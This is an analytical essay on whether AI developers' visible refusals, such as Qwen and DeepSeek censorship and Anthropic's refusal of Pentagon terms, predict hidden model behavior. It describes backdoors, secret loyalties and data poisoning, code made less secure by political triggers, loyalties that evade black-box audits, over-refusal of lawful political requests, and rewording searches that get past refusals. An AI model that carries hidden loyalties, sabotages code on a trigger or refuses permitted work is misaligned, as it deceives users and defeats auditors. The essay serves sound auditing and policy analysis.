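# What an AI developer's visible refusals and value choices reveal about its willingness to build in hidden behavior

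## What is being inferred, and from what

Companies that develop large language models decide what their models will refuse to do and what customers may use them for, and outsiders can observe many of those decisions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba offers for free download, often declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or makes false statements about them. Outsiders have also searched Qwen for behavior that Alibaba never announced. The company Hirundo found that one version writes more or less secure code depending on which client is named in its instructions, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). In the United States, the developer Anthropic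 refused to let the Department of War use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons, a position its chief executive set out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). A Pentagon official then warned of possible "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude, in a memorandum quoted in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Two federal courts have since disagreed about that fear.

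Both companies made a *visible value choice*, a decision outsiders can observe about what a model will say or do, or how customers may use it. The observers worry about *hidden behavior*, which someone deliberately builds into a model and keeps secret from its users, the businesses that operate it and the auditors who check it. Connecting the two requires an inference about the company, roughly that a developer who shapes its model this way in the open would also do it in secret.

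People have treated both Alibaba's refusals, which fit its government's demands, and Anthropic's defiance of its own government's demands as grounds for suspicion. So anyone who infers from such choices that a company would build in hidden behavior has to specify whose secret purposes that behavior would serve.

### Where behavior enters a model

Training begins with a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet. The developer's software adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, until the model predicts that text well. Nobody writes rules at this stage, called pre-training, so the developer influences the model through its choice of data. If the data omit a subject, the model will know little about it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that a model trained on a lot of state-controlled media can give more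 favorable portrayals of the leaders and institutions that those media promote.

People outside the company can also tamper with a model's training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used that text to train its R1 model, which gave users a way past the model's safeguards. The paper also cites an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden response in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

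After pre-training, a model can continue text but has no settled way of answering questions. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good answers and rewards the answers that raters prefer. Developers typically teach models to refuse at this stage. For example, Casademunt and colleagues repeatedly asked a Qwen3 model the same question about the Uyghurs, and it usually produced falsehoods but occasionally the truth. They conclude that the model has the knowledge and that its developer trained it to suppress it. Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne treat this stage as a route for attackers with inside access. The developer already has full access, so it doesn't need to sneak anything past its own filters.

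The remaining places lie outside the weights. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, puts ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An instruction to avoid a subject yields a refusal; an instruction to favor one supplier yields a hidden bias, and whoever runs the service can add it one day and delete it the next. A system prompt can also supply the condition under which some trained behavior appears. That is where Hirundo placed the client's name in its tests of Qwen3-Coder. (By early November 2026 the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team, and Hirundo distributes a modified Qwen of its own. Even if the gap is real, it need not be anyone's plan.)

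Finally, a separate program can inspect requests and answers and block some of them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chinese developers using such filters as well as training. The censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carries over to models distilled from it (trained on its outputs), which a filter alone would not explain. Whether a restriction comes from a filter or from training matters most for models with *open weights*, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run, inspect and alter them. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the serving software affects only the provider's own service, whereas a restriction in the weights is present in every copy. Someone who downloads a model therefore gets whatever training put in, including anything hidden, but not the filter or the provider's system prompt.

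Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was a term in a usage policy, which the federal court for the Northern District of California described as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The evidence about Anthropic is therefore a contract term, unlike the evidence about Alibaba, which is a property of the model. Claude also has trained-in refusals, but they did not start the dispute.

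### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a string of nonsense characters or a recognizable situation. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that behaves normally until the context suggests it is working on a US government codebase, and then introduces subtle vulnerabilities.

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden behavior that advances the interests of a particular person, company or state. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call this beneficiary the principal. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the maker of an ordinary backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response in advance, while the maker of a secret loyalty chooses a goal and the model selects whatever actions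 serve it in the situation at hand.

In practice the categories overlap, since a password can switch a loyalty on. Kwon and colleagues therefore place secret loyalties along two dimensions, which the research organization Forethought summarizes in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*:

- *Activation breadth* is the range of conditions under which the loyalty operates. At the narrow end, it waits for a trigger that the attacker defined. At the broad end, the model continuously assesses its context for opportunities.
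- *Action-space breadth* is the range of things the model may do once the loyalty is active. At the narrow end there is a single prescribed act, such as inserting one specific flaw into code. At the broad end the model chooses by its own judgment.

A hypothetical case in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* falls somewhere in the middle. An attacker working for Kim Jong Un trains Claude to behave normally on 99 percent of queries, but to nudge conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions toward the North Korean government's framing. The trigger is a whole subject area, and the model has to adapt the nudge to each conversation.

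Both definitions include intention. Kwon and colleagues mention a case in which xAI's deployed model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended. If that is right, Grok 4 behaved somewhat like a loyal model although nobody intended it to, and the episode reveals little about what xAI would agree to do.

The other part is concealment, which Kwon and colleagues use to separate secret loyalties from overt ones, such as directives in a developer's published specification. Public scrutiny and market pressure might correct an overt loyalty. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen is overt even if the developer never documents it, because anyone can discover it by asking. Slanted answers are harder to classify, because a reader who doesn't already know the subject can't tell a false or slanted answer from any other. Axios' *Chinese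 AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reported this kind of subtle slant about a year after the first wave of reports on DeepSeek's refusals.

An open refusal can have the same technical form as a backdoor, in which a condition triggers a response. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models are more likely to refuse a political request set in China than the same request set in a foreign or fictional country. Banerjee and Aarne put political bias on one scale with backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. They rank it as the least concerning of the three because evaluators can find it by prompting the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. But their scale orders attacks by sophistication, and they write mostly about outsiders and rogue insiders who tamper with a model. The scale gives no reason to think that a company responsible for open bias will go on to build backdoors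 or secret loyalties.

### Asked, willing, able, unnoticed

Suspicion of a developer tends to run several events together. Someone has to ask for the hidden behavior, and the developer has to agree. Its engineers then have to be able to produce the thing, and it has to escape notice afterwards. With the last two combined, the chance that a developer's model carries an undetected hidden behavior on someone's behalf is:

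P(asked) × P(agrees if asked) × P(succeeds unnoticed)

The second factor is the developer's *willingness*, meaning how likely it is to try to insert a hidden behavior if asked or tempted. The third is the chance that it succeeds if it agrees.

"Asked" here includes requests that come from inside the developer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk for secret loyalties, and describes a chief executive who directs an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. In that scenario the same person asks and agrees, so the first factor becomes the chance that the idea tempts them.

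The third factor is not negligible. According to Kwon and colleagues, it is already possible to give open-weight models proof-of-concept secret loyalties that evade black-box auditing, meaning tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. But *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that the training might fail by generalizing badly. For example, a model meant to favor Pyongyang might learn to support authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the loyalty. The essay adds that two experiments with implanted loyalties found no such spillover.

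Visible refusals bear only weakly on the first factor. China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, so its government does make demands of developers. But an observer can learn that from the rules themselves, and open demands about content are poor evidence of secret demands for sabotage. On ability, a trained refusal shows that a company can make a model's behavior depend on the subject of a request, but every serious developer can do that. Widely known refusals also don't show that a company could keep hidden behavior from being noticed.

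The remaining question is whether the company would be willing to build in hidden behavior. The closest observable evidence is what it did when a powerful party wanted its model shaped a certain way, or when its own principles were at stake. This evidence is indirect, because a company that follows a public content rule may still refuse to secretly weaken a customer's software.

Even a firm conclusion about a developer's willingness has a limited effect on the overall chance of undetected hidden behavior. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a secret request at 1 in 10 and the chance of carrying it out undetected at 1 in 2. If the developer were certain to agree, the overall chance would be 1 in 20.

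### How far a refusal should move the estimate

To judge how much a visible choice reveals about willingness, an auditor has to compare two probabilities, and it is easy to think about only one of them. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

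Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1 in 5 chance of rain is odds of 1 to 4. If a neighbor who is three times as likely to carry an umbrella on rainy days as on dry days walks out with one, the odds of rain triple to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent.

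Qwen's silence on Tiananmen might be offered as evidence that Alibaba would plant a hidden behavior if the Chinese government asked. A company willing to plant one would very probably censor Tiananmen, but a company that would refuse also has strong reasons to censor it if it wants to stay in business in China. If nearly all companies of both kinds would censor it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the silence should barely change the estimate, however objectionable it is in itself. The ratio rises above 1 only to the extent that companies unwilling to plant hidden behavior would have censored less. They may have some room to do so, since *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found Chinese models that do criticize the government, including GLM-5.3 Flash, which answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

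Whether Anthropic's public refusal of the Pentagon is evidence for or against hidden behavior depends on whom that behavior would serve. The refusal counts against the claim that the company would secretly alter Claude for the US government, because a pliable company would have been less likely to refuse publicly with an agreement worth up to $200 million in place. The likelihood ratio for that claim is therefore below 1. The Pentagon's concern was instead that Anthropic might covertly impose its own limits. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May 2026 a government lawyer raised the possibility of "red line" restrictions in the software "that the government isn't aware of". Anthropic's lawyer disputed this. For this second claim the ratio could plausibly exceed 1, since a company with no firm views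 about how the military uses its model has little motive to restrict it in secret.

Anthropic could either refuse the Pentagon's terms or accept them, and the probabilities of those two outcomes sum to 1 whether a given claim is true or false. So if refusing raises the probability of the claim, accepting would have had to lower it. An observer who would have become more suspicious of covert limits in Claude whichever answer Anthropic gave has made a mistake.

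## Four views on whether visible choices are a warning

Much of the disagreement among the lawmakers, officials and judges who argue about DeepSeek and Anthropic is over how large the likelihood ratio is, though they don't use that term. Some think a visible value choice is real evidence of willingness to build in hidden behavior. Others think it is no evidence, or evidence of the opposite. Still others would rather not judge the developer's character. They either ask which governments can give the developer orders, or test the model and ignore where it came from.

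### Visible choices are a warning

The argument that visible choices are a warning starts with the staff and training process a developer needs to make its model refuse. The same staff could plant a hidden slant or a deliberate flaw by running that process with different examples. If the company trained the refusals to satisfy a government, it also has a standing relationship with the party most likely to ask for more, and it has already put that party's wishes ahead of its users'.

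The House Select Committee on China made a case of this kind in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), under the heading "Censorship by Design". It said that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85 percent of its responses to suppress content on democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, without telling users. The Taipei Times (2025) gave the figure as "up to 85 percent", and both figures presumably describe only answers on those subjects. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal".

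According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee found that DeepSeek "covertly manipulates" its results "as required by Chinese law". The law is public, but DeepSeek doesn't tell users which answers it has altered, and the committee seems to count that as covert. On this reading, there is little need to infer whether the company would build in hidden behavior, because it already deceives its users on a government's behalf. Sabotage would be a more harmful case of the same thing.

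An apparent example came in November 2025, when the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Jack Burnham and Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, responded in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) that China's top models "don't simply follow the Communist Party line — they act on it".

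Burnham and Siskind blamed R1's biases rather than poor training data because, they said, the flaws appeared only after R1 had finished reasoning. But CrowdStrike's researchers described that timing only for refusals, in which R1 planned an answer and then declined to give it. They also thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose.

Darin LaHood, whom Axios (2025) described as the only Republican on both the House intelligence and China committees, drew a broader conclusion. Uren (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that LaHood told Politico the research showed the Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored a bill with LaHood to ban DeepSeek from government devices, had said nearly the same thing that February, according to the television station KERO. The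 evidence then concerned user data, so LaHood's reading of the coding study seems to rest more on a prior judgment of the Party, which may well be right, than on anything CrowdStrike measured.

US defense officials reasoned similarly about Anthropic, although Anthropic had defied its government. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who wrote the memorandum about "hidden biases or backdoors", used Anthropic's visible conduct to judge what it might do in secret. According to the Northern District of California, Michael wrote that the risk rose during contract talks when Anthropic insisted on terms that would restrict the Department of War more than the law does. It rose again when Anthropic, by his account, asked for an approval role in operations, and again when the company aired the dispute in the press and questioned how the military was using Claude.

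The officials' best argument is that a developer with strong convictions about military use could put more restrictions into the next version of its model without announcing them. The Department eventually backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a copy of Claude already running on military systems, but Anthropic trains each new version and deliberately instills values in it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions encoded in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

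### Open conduct is no warning, and may be reassuring

Two judges rejected the officials' reasoning about Anthropic. The Department had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and such a designation lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive work. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set aside one designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented when the D.C. Circuit upheld the other.

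Lin wrote that the law before her was directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She said the government had not explained its "inferential leap" from Anthropic's forthright insistence on its terms to the fear that it would poison its models. She noted that many defense software vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

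Henderson told the government's opponents at the May 2026 hearing, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her later dissent, she argued that the statute does not cover suppliers who are "honest and upfront" about enforcing limits the government dislikes, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

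Both opinions depend on the difference between refusing a customer and deceiving one. A customer can respond to a usage ban by negotiating, complying or buying elsewhere, but can't respond to sabotage they don't know about. The government's examples of Claude's restrictions included refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Staff there could see that Claude had refused, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

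One can go further and count openness as evidence against deceit. If Anthropic had wanted to limit military uses secretly, the easiest way would have been to accept the Department's "all lawful uses" clause, keep the contract and train the limits into the next version of Claude. Instead it refused openly, which invited closer inspection and put its access to military systems at risk. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Department move off Claude if it preferred another vendor, an offer that someone planning sabotage would have little reason to make.

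So strong convictions make covert limits somewhat more probable, an open refusal makes them less probable, and the likelihood ratio depends on which effect is larger. The government's lawyers replied that a company that can't get its way in negotiations might turn to sabotage. Lin found nothing in the record to support this. The sequence isn't absurd, though, and evidence could help show whether companies behave that way.

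The corresponding argument about Chinese developers is that refusals required by published rules show only that a company obeys those rules. China's interim measures on generative AI, as CrowdStrike summarizes them, require services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek's refusals fit that requirement. A researcher writing for the Internet Governance Project accepted that DeepSeek censors under Chinese law but disputed that it is a propaganda machine.

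The researcher questioned R1 in Korean in January 2025. R1 was first asked directly whether Xi Jinping was an authoritarian dictator. It acknowledged authoritarian policies but added that the Chinese people supported him. The researcher then led it step by step through Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Communist Party's problems. By the end, R1 described forced labor and mass surveillance in Xinjiang and gave a detailed account of Xi's "dictatorial" conduct.

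These were leading questions, so the answers don't show what an ordinary user would read, but they do suggest that the censorship was shallow. According to The Washington Times (2025), the testing company Promptfoo similarly thought that DeepSeek had applied its censorship "by brute force", which made it easy to detect. One would expect roughly this from a company that does little more than what its regulator checks, but also from a company in a hurry.

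The argument is stronger for refusals than for falsehoods. A rule published in China does little to help readers elsewhere recognize that a fluent paragraph about Xinjiang is false.

### Legal exposure matters more than values

Governments could justify restricting the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei by asking who could give the company orders and whether it could refuse, without finding a backdoor in its equipment. In guidance to telecoms carriers in August 2018, for example, Australia warned about vendors likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government. It didn't name Huawei or need to show that any vendor had done something wrong.

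The same reasoning applies to AI developers. A company's values can change when its owner or chief executive does, and outsiders can judge those values only by conduct that the company controls. A state keeps its powers over the company whatever the company's staff believe. On this view, Qwen's silence about Tiananmen adds very little evidence about the risk of hidden behavior, because the state could give the same orders to a Chinese developer whose model discussed Tiananmen freely.

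Much of the American case against DeepSeek takes this form, even when its proponents also complain about censorship. The House committee found that DeepSeek's owner has links to the Party and that the company's infrastructure is connected to firms such as China Mobile. LaHood said in February 2025 that the United States couldn't allow "a CCP company" to obtain sensitive data (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also cited an ABC News report that code on DeepSeek's website could send user data to China Mobile, a state-backed company barred from doing business in the United States. Both concerns would remain even if R1 answered every question about Taiwan candidly.

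A buyer who reasons this way can act without determining the developer's intent, because even a small risk can be enough reason to switch when a substitute is easy to find. Uren thought LaHood's remarks about the CrowdStrike study were "not entirely justified" from a narrow technical point of view, but didn't object much to a ban because there are plenty of other models to choose from. Australia, South Korea and Taiwan had already barred DeepSeek from government devices.

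American developers are exposed to government pressure too. Before labeling Anthropic a risk, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private production, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. A foreign ministry considering Claude could reasonably pay more attention to that threat than to Anthropic's refusal.

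The weakness of this approach is that it covers only orders from a state. A chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model doesn't need a legal power to compel anyone. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, applies a variant of the approach to the company itself. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can create a risk "even without an intent to sabotage". Like the Huawei restrictions, this argument sets motive aside, but it concerns the vendor's power over its customer rather than a state's power over the vendor.

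### Test the model, whatever its origin

CrowdStrike's researchers concluded that companies using a model for coding, or as any other kind of agent, should test it thoroughly in the environment where they will use it, because generic benchmarks aren't enough. R1 wrote code about as well as its competitors when the instructions were neutral, so an ordinary benchmark would probably have missed the problem. The tests have to include details of the buyer's own work, such as who its clients are and where they operate.

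The main attraction of testing is that it can reveal a fault regardless of how it got there. An honest developer may release a model that outsiders have poisoned, or one with a defect that nobody intended. Judging the developer's character, even correctly, would miss both. The same tests can also be applied to every supplier. Ian Webster, Promptfoo's chief executive, called DeepSeek an extreme case but said that all AI models have "hidden constraints that reflect their creators' priorities", and the company published a free tool for finding them. CrowdStrike and Promptfoo are both security businesses, so they have an interest in recommending tests, though the recommendation may still be right.

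According to Lin's order, the Department of War and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. Lin noted that the government did not explain in the record why these tests would be insufficient to identify hidden biases.

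According to Courthouse News, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could encode restrictions the Department had no way to monitor. Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the D.C. Circuit majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, Bloomberg Government reported. Both sides can use this point. If nobody can see inside any large model, Claude is no more suspect than its competitors, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. But if tests can't establish what a model will do, the buyer has to rely partly on trust in the maker, which makes the maker's conduct relevant.

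### Where the views are compatible

Most of these positions answer different questions, so one person can hold several of them. Legal exposure affects whether anyone asks a developer for a hidden behavior and how serious the consequences of refusing would be. The developer's past conduct is evidence about whether it would agree, and testing affects whether the result would go unnoticed. A ministry could decide that DeepSeek's refusals reveal nothing about its intentions, but still keep R1 off its machines because of Chinese law and test whatever American model it bought instead.

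The people quoted above combine them. LaHood objects both to what DeepSeek's models do and to who might control the company. Henderson saw no malice in Anthropic's conduct. According to Courthouse News, she also said at the hearing that Congress had written the law for hostile nations and other bad actors. She was considering who the supplier was and whom it might serve, as well as how it had behaved.

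CrowdStrike's researchers think that any model could have biases like R1's, but they are especially concerned about models whose developers may have trained them to adhere to particular ideological values. They treat a visible value choice as a warning about the product and a reason to test it harder, without accusing the company. Uren makes the same point about xAI's Grok, whose answers rated Elon Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren takes this as a sign that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results.

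Someone can also consistently be alarmed by DeepSeek's censorship and reassured by Anthropic's refusal if their worry in both cases is that an AI system might secretly serve its developer's own government. Lin and Henderson were judging a company that had told its customer directly about its restrictions. Their reasoning extends fairly easily to a Chinese developer's open refusals, but not to an undisclosed falsehood about the Uyghurs, which is hardly "honest and upfront".

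Michael and Lin directly disagreed about the same developer and the same secret purpose. Both asked whether Anthropic's insistence on its terms pointed to covert interference with the military's use of Claude. Michael thought it did, and Lin found no basis for thinking so.

### The questions that divide them

Five factual questions lie behind these disagreements:

1. Are visible refusals the developer's own choice? If the law leaves a company in China no alternative, its refusals reveal little about the company, and the House committee's argument has to rest on other evidence. If some developers restrict more than the law requires, the excess is their own doing and could be informative.
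2. Can an open value choice produce hidden effects that nobody planned? Burnham and Siskind treat R1's flawed code as a sign that the model acts on the Party's line, while CrowdStrike's researchers suspect an accidental side effect of political training. If they are right, the flaws are a reason to test R1 and weak evidence about what DeepSeek would agree to do.
3. Does a company's open conduct predict its secret conduct? Michael expected a company that fought openly for its limits to be more likely to impose them covertly. Lin and Henderson saw no such connection, and a company's candor might even make deceit less likely.
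4. Which laws can force a hidden change, and could the developer disclose the order? A power to demand user data or to ban certain content is not necessarily a power to order sabotage of a model. If a law does reach that far and also forbids disclosure, a developer's public assurances are worth much less.
5. Can testing the model replace judging its maker? If tests reliably find hidden behavior, buyers have little need to estimate anyone's willingness to build it in. The more that tests miss, the more a buyer's decision depends on the developer's record and on who can give it orders.

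## Are visible refusals the developer's own choice?

Psychologists have studied the general question of what an observer can infer about a person from what they do. In 1965 Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed that an act is most revealing when the person chose it freely and most other people would have acted differently. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, illustrate the second condition with a vote to prohibit alcohol. An observer who already knows that everyone favors prohibition learns nothing from seeing one more person vote for it. Gilbert and Malone (1995) illustrate the first condition with a balloon that rises on a windy day. It may contain helium, or the wind may be lifting it.

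In both cases the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it may be for Qwen's silence on Tiananmen.

Jones and Harris tested whether people reason this way. They gave each of 51 Duke University students a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, which they presented as another student's exam answer. Some essays defended Castro and others criticized him. The Duke students also saw the exam question, which either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. They then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favor).

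When the writer had chosen the side, the average estimate was 59.6 for a pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for an anti-Castro essay, a gap of 42 points. When the exam question had dictated the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9, a gap of 21 points. The students made some allowance for the instruction, but they still inferred an attitude from a side the writer hadn't chosen. Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had missed or disbelieved the instruction. In a second experiment, they used speeches for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they don't hold, and had some participants first write an assigned speech themselves. They concluded from all their experiments that people allow for constraints, but perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

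Psychologists disagree about whether this is a mistake. Jones (1979), in *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, acknowledged that critics could blame the design of the early experiments for the result, but treated the tendency as an error. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue that the students' judgments look wrong only if one assumes that situations and dispositions determine behavior completely. If an instruction makes an essay likely but not certain, the essay still gives some information about its writer.

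The same is true of a refusal, but it may provide very little information. Suppose that 99 percent of the companies that would plant a hidden behavior on request censor Tiananmen, and that 90 percent of the companies that would decline also censor it. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so an auditor who started with a 20 percent estimate that a company is willing should raise it to just under 22 percent. To replace these invented numbers with better estimates, the auditor needs to know how much freedom Chinese developers have to choose what their models refuse.

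### What Chinese rules require of a model's answers

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires upholding "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

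Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before public release. The regulator counted 238 services that completed this filing in 2024. Providers must also use lawful training data, screen for illegal content and retrain models that produce it. A technical document, TC260-003, and the national standard that followed it, GB/T 45654-2025, turn these duties into banks of test questions and refusal thresholds.

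The regulator can fine companies or shut them down, and it checks whether they comply. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that the regulator's teams audited models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. The regulator also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. In June, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had improved its blocking of political and pornographic content. According to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), the authorities reportedly ordered two AI services in July 2023 to close for failing to meet legal requirements.

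A company that won't accept these duties has to stay out of the Chinese chatbot market, so every company operating there has agreed to them, whether eagerly or reluctantly.

A company that censors reluctantly, because the regulator could close it down, might still give in to a secret demand to build in hidden behavior for the same reason, although that demand would probably rest on China's intelligence laws rather than the country's content rules.

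The rules also leave developers a lot to decide. Article 4 names broad harms, and each company has to work out which questions fall under them. It can then refuse those questions, change the subject or recite the official position, and it can restrict the model itself or add a separate filter. These decisions might reveal something about the company even when the basic duty to censor doesn't.

### How often the models refuse

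Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Because a model's answers vary, they aimed to ask each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The non-Chinese models, from OpenAI and the Llama family, refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave more answers that missed every key fact. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

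These gaps could have arisen without the developers deciding to censor anything. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of material from the Chinese internet, and therefore from the models' training data. Pan and Xu reasoned that this would mostly affect answers in Chinese. The models did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

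Pan and Xu picked out 30 questions on subjects that people can discuss publicly in China, and the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on these. So the models' origin seems to matter mainly on politically sensitive subjects. If the gap instead came from Chinese developers having less computing power, or customers who want different things, their models should also do badly on the milder questions.

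The timing of the releases is also consistent with regulation having an effect. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the three later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and they point out that its academic origins could also explain the difference. ChatGLM also refused more than three times as often as any of the non-Chinese models, even though it was released before the new rules applied. China already had extensive rules on internet content, so its developers didn't necessarily censor voluntarily.

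Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The refusals are also hard to use as evidence of a company's willingness to build in hidden behavior, because a company that censored out of conviction would produce the same pattern as one that censored out of fear, with many refusals on sensitive subjects and few elsewhere. Their comparisons make missing data and weak technology less convincing as full explanations, but can't distinguish conviction from fear.

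### The same request in a different country

Liu and colleagues looked more closely at what the models refuse. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen who wants help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition or writing about a policy. Each request came in three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place, and only the names of the cities and the government changed. They then compared how often ten models explicitly refused, including four from Chinese companies and four from American ones. In English, the results were:

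| Developers | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese companies | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Changing a request's setting from a foreign country to China raised the refusal rate of the Chinese companies' models by about 62 percentage points. General caution can't explain this, because the same models received otherwise identical requests. The Chinese model Kimi, for example, offered a practical framework for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but steered the user toward official channels when the cities were Chinese.

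The models also refused organizing more often than criticism. Across all three settings, the Chinese companies' models refused 59.7 percent of requests that involved mobilizing other people and 32.6 percent of those that didn't. They refused 53.7 percent of the mobilizing requests even when the citizen wanted to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors similarly removed posts that could bring people together but left up a good deal of harsh criticism.

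But the models were less selective than those censors. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without trying to organize anyone, even though most of them could distinguish criticism from mobilization. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify requests instead of helping with them, three did so without refusing and correctly labeled 95 percent of the purely critical requests as non-mobilizing.

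Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much as a precaution, because answering a forbidden question is worse for them than refusing a permitted one. Training against other kinds of harm may also have led the models to refuse questions that look sensitive, or the models may have learned from the state media in their training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Only the first involves a decision about political content, and the developer could have made even that decision out of fear of the regulator.

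The American companies' models refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, though the companies presumably had no Chinese regulator to satisfy. So at least some extra caution about Chinese politics can develop without Chinese legal pressure or loyalty to the Chinese state.

This is also why Liu and colleagues think refusal rates alone are misleading. In a separate test, they compared harmful political requests with harmful non-political ones of similar severity. The Chinese models' excess refusal rate over the American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the possible relabelings of the eight models as Chinese or American gave a difference at least that large. The effect also vanished when they left out two permissive American models, so a comparison between countries can depend heavily on which models are chosen.

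A count of refusals also misses other ways of withholding help. When Liu and colleagues repeated the citizen requests in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in English, for instance by recommending official channels. A restriction can also be easy to get around even when the refusal rate is high. An automated search for new wordings recovered the content in 74.5 percent of the English cases that Chinese-developed models had first refused.

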